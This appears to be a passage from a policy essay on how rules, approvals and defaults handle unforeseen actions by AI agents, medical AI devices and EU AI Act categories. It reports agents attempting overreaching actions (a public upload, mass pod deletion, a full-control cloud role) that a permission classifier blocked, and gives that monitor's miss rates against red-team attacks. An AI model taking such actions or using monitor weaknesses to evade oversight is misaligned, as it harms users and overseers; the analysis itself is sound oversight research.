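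That argument depends on the record being informative, and one test is whether anyone measured harm. When a user approves 300 commands, the record shows whether they caused damage only if somebody checked what they did. Anthropic measured harm when it compared auto mode with manual approval, but its sample of flagged sessions makes the comparison hard to interpret. It has published no such figures for the allow rules that users wrote.

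AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers led by a team at MIT looked at 1,357 FDA-authorised AI medical devices and found only three that had been tested on whether they improved patients' health. A long chain of devices, each cleared by comparison with an earlier one, therefore shows that the FDA repeatedly accepted the comparisons, but it is little evidence that patients did better.

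Another test is whether the record is long enough for a rare, severe failure to have appeared in it. If an action fails with probability *p*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

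*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 commands without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. After 3,000, it could still be as high as about 0.1%. If each failure costs €10,000, a 0.1% failure rate means an expected loss of €10 per command, the same as in the earlier example where a reviewer who caught half of the harmful actions was worth the cost.

An individual developer's experience is almost useless for judging the risk of catastrophic failures. To show that an agent destroys a live database less than once in 100,000 commands, a developer would need about 300,000 commands without such a failure. At 200 commands a day and 220 working days a year, that would take almost seven years. A vendor could collect that many in a day by combining its customers' records, so it is much better placed to learn from experience, if it finds out about the failures.

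The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. In the Trajectory Labs tests described earlier, none of the 720 attacks on each Claude model in auto mode succeeded. If those attacks were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. But the tests ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the rate could be as high as about 4%. The right upper limit is probably between the two, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test, because a real attacker who fails can try something new.

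A record can also become outdated when the model changes. The March preview of auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while the attack tests in July used Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5. A developer who had 3,000 clean commands with the older models had no such record with the newer ones. The old record is still some evidence, because the models are related and newer ones are often more reliable, but 3/*n* no longer gives a valid limit. The same is true if the developer moves the agent from a test project to a live one.

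Even a well-supported decision to loosen a rule can turn out to be wrong, so it also matters whether somebody can tighten the rule again. Auto mode is fairly easy to tighten, because an administrator can set a different default for the whole organisation or turn the mode off. The White House's order to review the Pentagon directive every year gives officials a regular chance to tighten it. A chain of device precedents is harder to correct, because later products have already reached patients by the time anyone questions an early precedent.

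Allow rules are easy to delete, but someone has to remember they exist. A company could make each rule expire after 90 days unless the developer renewed it, and show the developer which commands the rule had allowed during that time. A developer who wrote a rule for Python tests might then see that it had also allowed a script that changed the customer database.

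## Actions that no category foresaw

A developer who lets an agent run every Python command, while thinking only of tests, has also allowed commands they never considered. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that all rules have this problem. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but the definition of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars.

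Better drafting helps only up to a point. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are unsettled too, because they have never applied them to unforeseen cases. The people who wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but they may never have considered how much of it they would give up to let a child drive an electric toy car, so somebody has to decide when the first one arrives.

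Hart's critic Lon Fuller replied with a case where the wording seems clear. Some residents want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but few of the people who made the rule would want to keep it out.

In this section, an action is novel if the boundary does not classify it, as with the toy car, or classifies it in a way that the boundary's authors would reject, as with the memorial. This does not depend on how new the technology is. A fracture detector built on the latest model may fit an old category, while an ordinary email can be a novel action if an AI agent sends it and it ends somebody's tenancy.

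### What happens by default

Until somebody decides whether a novel case needs review, a default has to apply. A default-in rule requires review until somebody exempts the case, while a default-out rule lets it go without review until somebody decides it needs one.

| Regime | What happens to an unforeseen case | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | A device with no precedent starts in class III | The FDA, at the maker's request |
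| Pentagon directive | A weapon that selects its own targets needs senior review unless an exemption covers it | Senior officials, by approval or waiver |
| EU AI Act | An unlisted use stays outside Annex III | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Coding agent, Manual mode | Most actions that no rule settles wait for approval | The user |
| Coding agent, auto mode | A permission classifier judges the action by its likely effect | The user, in most cases, by asking for that exact action |

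Even rules that cover systems by default miss software that falls outside their definitions. US device law applies only to software that counts as a device, and the Pentagon directive applies only to software that counts as a weapon, which targeting software may not.

### A device with no precedent

A new medical device automatically goes into class III if its maker cannot point to an equivalent device already lawfully on the market, so a fairly harmless invention can start in the same class as an implanted pacemaker. In 1997 Congress created a way out of this default, the De Novo route. At first a maker could use it only after trying and failing to show equivalence, but since July 2012 makers have been able to apply directly, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*.

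The maker has to show that the rules for class I or II would give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a guide for applicants, gives a target of 150 days for a decision, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the maker. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it, but can seek full approval or apply again with better evidence. If the FDA agrees, it creates a category for that type of device, and later makers can cite the first device as a precedent.

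IDx-DR, the software that checks for diabetic eye disease, took this route in 2018. A doctor photographs the patient's retinas and uploads the images to a server. If the software detects more than mild disease, the doctor receives an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and otherwise a recommendation to test again in a year. The FDA reviewed data from a trial with 900 patients, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a database entry on the device, dates the decision to 11 April, 89 days into the process. The median for AI devices on this route in 2024 was longer, at 372 days.

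The FDA allowed IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and only with one model of camera. The new category was wider. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* defines it as prescription software with an adaptive algorithm that screens images of the eye for retinal diseases or conditions, and puts it in class II. For a later version, described in FDA's *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company only had to show equivalence to a device already on the market. The company had to justify the first autonomous test of this kind without the category, class and precedent that its successors had.

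Delay also harms people. Malvina Eydelman, an FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, said that about half of patients with diabetes did not see their eye doctor every year. A test in an ordinary doctor's office could reach some of them, but not while it is under review.

The default also works only if somebody recognises that the device is new, which a distant precedent can hide.

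### A use that is not on the list

The European Commission describes the list of uses in Annex III as exhaustive. An unlisted use, however dangerous, does not become high-risk under Annex III until somebody amends the list.

Under the European Union's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the uses already listed. Besides the size and reversibility of the harm and people's dependence on the outcome, the Commission has to consider:

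- how widely people use the system, or are likely to, and how sensitive its data are;
- how independently it acts, and whether a person can override it;
- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern;
- how much power its user has over the people affected;
- how much good it does;
- whether other EU law already offers redress or prevents the risk.

When the Commission decides whether to list a use, it considers whether a person can override the system, but a maker cannot take its own product off the list by adding a reviewer.

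The Commission adopts the amendment itself. According to the European Union's amended text, the amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A ninth area would need new legislation. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the areas need extending. Purely commercial harm, such as the loss of a company's database, could not justify an addition under Article 7.

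The European Commission must consider every year whether the list needs changing. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), discusses chatbots that offer therapy or emotional support but do not count as medical devices. One member state asked whether they should be high-risk, and many outside respondents raised similar worries. The Commission found that most of them fit none of the listed uses. The worst might fall under the Act's ban on manipulative systems, and those that recognise emotions are already listed. For the rest, the Commission decided to watch the market and collect evidence before considering an amendment.

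Another member state wanted to add AI that helps authorities decide who gets a driving licence, a firearms licence or a permit to work with explosives. The Commission replied that there was "scant evidence" to justify this and chose monitoring again.

Records of past incidents are a poor test for new uses. The Commission examined a database of 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, which draws mostly on press reports. The press will rarely report that software wrongly refused someone a licence, and a product that nobody used before June 2025 could not appear in the database. Under Article 7, the Commission can also act on serious concern about likely harm, without waiting for injuries. Caution was still understandable in May 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems had not started and many governments thought it too early to change the list.

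The two defaults also give makers different incentives to produce evidence. The FDA would not have let the maker of IDx-DR sell it without data, so the company had a strong reason to supply them. The maker of a support chatbot can already sell it, and a study that found harm might only bring the product under stricter rules.

### Judging an action by its effect

A permission classifier does not need a category for every action. It returns a decision on any action it receives, although the decision may be one that the user or Anthropic would reject.

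The best evidence on unfamiliar cases comes from Apollo Research's test with attacks that Anthropic never saw. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures include the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic. If the classifier had at first missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, it would now miss about eight (six of the original 12 and about two of the other 88).

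Anthropic made this progress mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. That makes sense, because three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company could each have been routine elsewhere.

| What the agent tried | Where it might be routine | What made it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site | An open-source project | The report was meant for an internal drive, but the upload had failed |
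| Stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queue deletions | Clearing up after a finished test | Training jobs were still running on hundreds of AI chips |
| Use a cloud role with full control of the account | Setting up a new administrator | The request was for read-only access to billing |

A rule that matched the text of commands would have trouble with all three, because the danger came from the destination, the timing or the request. In each case the agent then found a safer way or checked with the user.

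Anthropic picked these examples, and all of them are successes. They also involve familiar kinds of harm (a leak, a mass deletion and excessive access). A classifier that recognises a leak by an unusual route may still miss a kind of harm that nobody told it to look for. Anthropic does tell it to look for irreversible actions in general, so it has some chance of catching harms that aren't on any list. But an earlier version did poorly on the unclear requests in Ji and colleagues' test, and requests are often unclear when an agent's job is new.

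### Agents that know when to ask

An agent could also recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask before it acts. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents tasks with important details missing. The agents did much better when they could get those details from a user, but the models tested struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. Newer models may well be better at this, but noticing missing details is the harder half of the problem, because an agent that does not notice them has no reason to ask.

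Robotics researchers have a more exact method. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues consider a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave, with a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model proposes several next steps and estimates how likely each is to be right. The robot keeps every step above a cut-off, then acts if only one remains or asks for help if there are several.

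The cut-off comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The designers choose an error rate *ε* that they can accept, then use practice tasks with known answers to set the cut-off so that

P(the right step is among those kept) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

With *ε* = 0.1, the right step is among those kept in at least 90% of tasks on average. A model that is often confidently wrong gets a looser cut-off, so it keeps more options and asks more often.

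This guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same mix as the practice tasks. It probably still covers a task with a third bowl, but a novel action may not resemble anything in the practice set, and then the robot can be confident and wrong without the method detecting it. Asking therefore handles ordinary ambiguity well, but somebody still has to decide what an agent may do when it is confident enough not to ask.

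### Permitted steps that add up

Some unforeseen actions are made up entirely of permitted ones. Suppose an office manager lets a shopping agent place any order under €50 without approval, and the agent restocks the office with 80 orders of €45 each. Every order followed the rule, but the manager would have wanted to approve the €3,600 total. Nobody was trying to avoid approval, unlike when an organisation splits a decision to escape the law.

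Risks add up in the same way. If each of an agent's 400 steps has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%.

A rule that called for review only when a single step had a 1% chance of harm would let the whole job through.

The European Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem by extending their rule on connected software to AI agents. An agent's linked actions count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. For example, an agent might read employees' calendars, measure how long they take to answer messages, and suggest who should get the next project. Allocating work based on individual behaviour is a listed high-risk use, even though each of these steps looks clerical.

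The draft's test is whether the linked actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. That works well for a product whose maker designed the sequence. It is harder to apply when a manager types "help me staff this project" and the agent chooses the steps itself, because the maker of a general agent may never have thought of using it for staffing.

### An agent with no single purpose

Companies now sell personal agents that shop, make bookings and send messages through accounts the user connects. Suppose a man asks one to help his mother move to a smaller flat. It books a van, chooses a self-employed cleaner after comparing a dozen profiles, and emails the landlord to end her tenancy.

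The email is the most serious of the three, because if the agent gets the date wrong, she could lose her home before the new one is ready. Yet Annex III has no entry for it. The choice of cleaner comes closer to being covered, because the Commission counts a website that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers as high-risk.

The agent's maker would probably describe its purpose as helping with everyday tasks. Under the European Commission's draft, the maker can consistently exclude the listed uses, in which case the agent is not high-risk and the email goes out. Otherwise, it can accept the high-risk label and design the whole agent, including van bookings, so that people can oversee it. Even then, the email can go out without anyone's approval, because the Act does not require human sign-off for it.

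The Act's other duties do not fill this gap. Someone who uses an agent for private purposes does not count as a "deployer", so the son would not have the Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. An employer that turned the agent into a hiring tool would take on the maker's duties, but under the Digital Omnibus the maker need not hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have to prove that the system meets the rules without being able to demand the maker's records.

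EU lawmakers foresaw that agents would fit badly into existing categories. The Omnibus classifies AI systems by technology so that authorities can record which kinds each outside assessor is competent to examine, and one code covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agentic AI. Annex III has no entry for emerging uses, so an assessor can be authorized to examine an agent that no one is required to submit for assessment.

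For an agent like this, requiring sign-off for particular actions works better than requiring it for the whole product. A permission system could allow the van booking and hold the email for approval, but only if it could detect what the email would do.

### Reviewing or releasing the unknown

The earlier condition for worthwhile review, *d* × *p* × *H* > *c*, seems useless for a novel action, because nobody knows the probability of harm *p*. It can be rearranged to show how large *p* has to be:

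*p* > *c* / (*d* × *H*).

Suppose a review costs €2, including the delay, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. If a mistaken notice to a landlord does €5,000 of damage, review is worth its cost when the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.08%, or one in 1,250. If a mistaken restaurant booking costs €10, the chance must exceed 40%. A rough estimate of the chance is enough in both cases. The default for an unfamiliar action should therefore depend mainly on how much lasting damage it could do, and much less on its unfamiliarity.

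Few AI devices take the De Novo route, so the FDA can examine each one closely. But an agent might meet a dozen unfamiliar situations in an afternoon, and if it asked about all of them, the extra prompts would weaken the review of everything else.

Letting actions outside every category proceed without human sign-off avoids interruptions for approval, but people may be harmed before anyone updates the categories. That is tolerable if they can get a refund. It is much harder to defend when someone in a crisis has relied on an untested support chatbot.

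Two mixed designs could reduce these drawbacks. The first is a residual clause, which covers any unlisted case that poses as much risk as the listed ones. The US memorandum M-25-21 already has something like this because its definition of high-impact AI covers more than its listed uses, but agencies apply that definition to their own systems. In the second design, the EU could let a national authority treat an unlisted use as high-risk for a year while the Commission considers an amendment. Makers would lose some of the certainty the list gives them, so the authority should have to publish its reasons, and the temporary label should expire if the Commission does not act.

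In a temporary hold, an agent prepares an action and waits for the user's approval. The important choice is what happens if the user does not reply. The agent should not send a notice to a landlord without a reply, but it could buy a train ticket after ten minutes if the user can cancel it for free. Holds can also do harm, for instance if an agent spots a fraudulent payment and has to wait for permission to freeze the card. An agent should not have to wait before taking an action that prevents damage and is easy to reverse.

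Limits on total effect are the best protection against permitted steps whose effects add up, because nobody has to predict which steps an agent will take. With a limit of €500 a day, the shopping agent would have stopped after 11 orders and shown the office manager the full list. A limit on how many processes an agent may stop in an hour would have halted the attempt across 2,000 pods near the beginning, however the classifier had labelled it. But these limits only work on effects that someone can count. The email to the landlord costs nothing, goes to one person and deletes no data, so no such limit would stop it. Only a hold or a reviewer who understood the email could do that.
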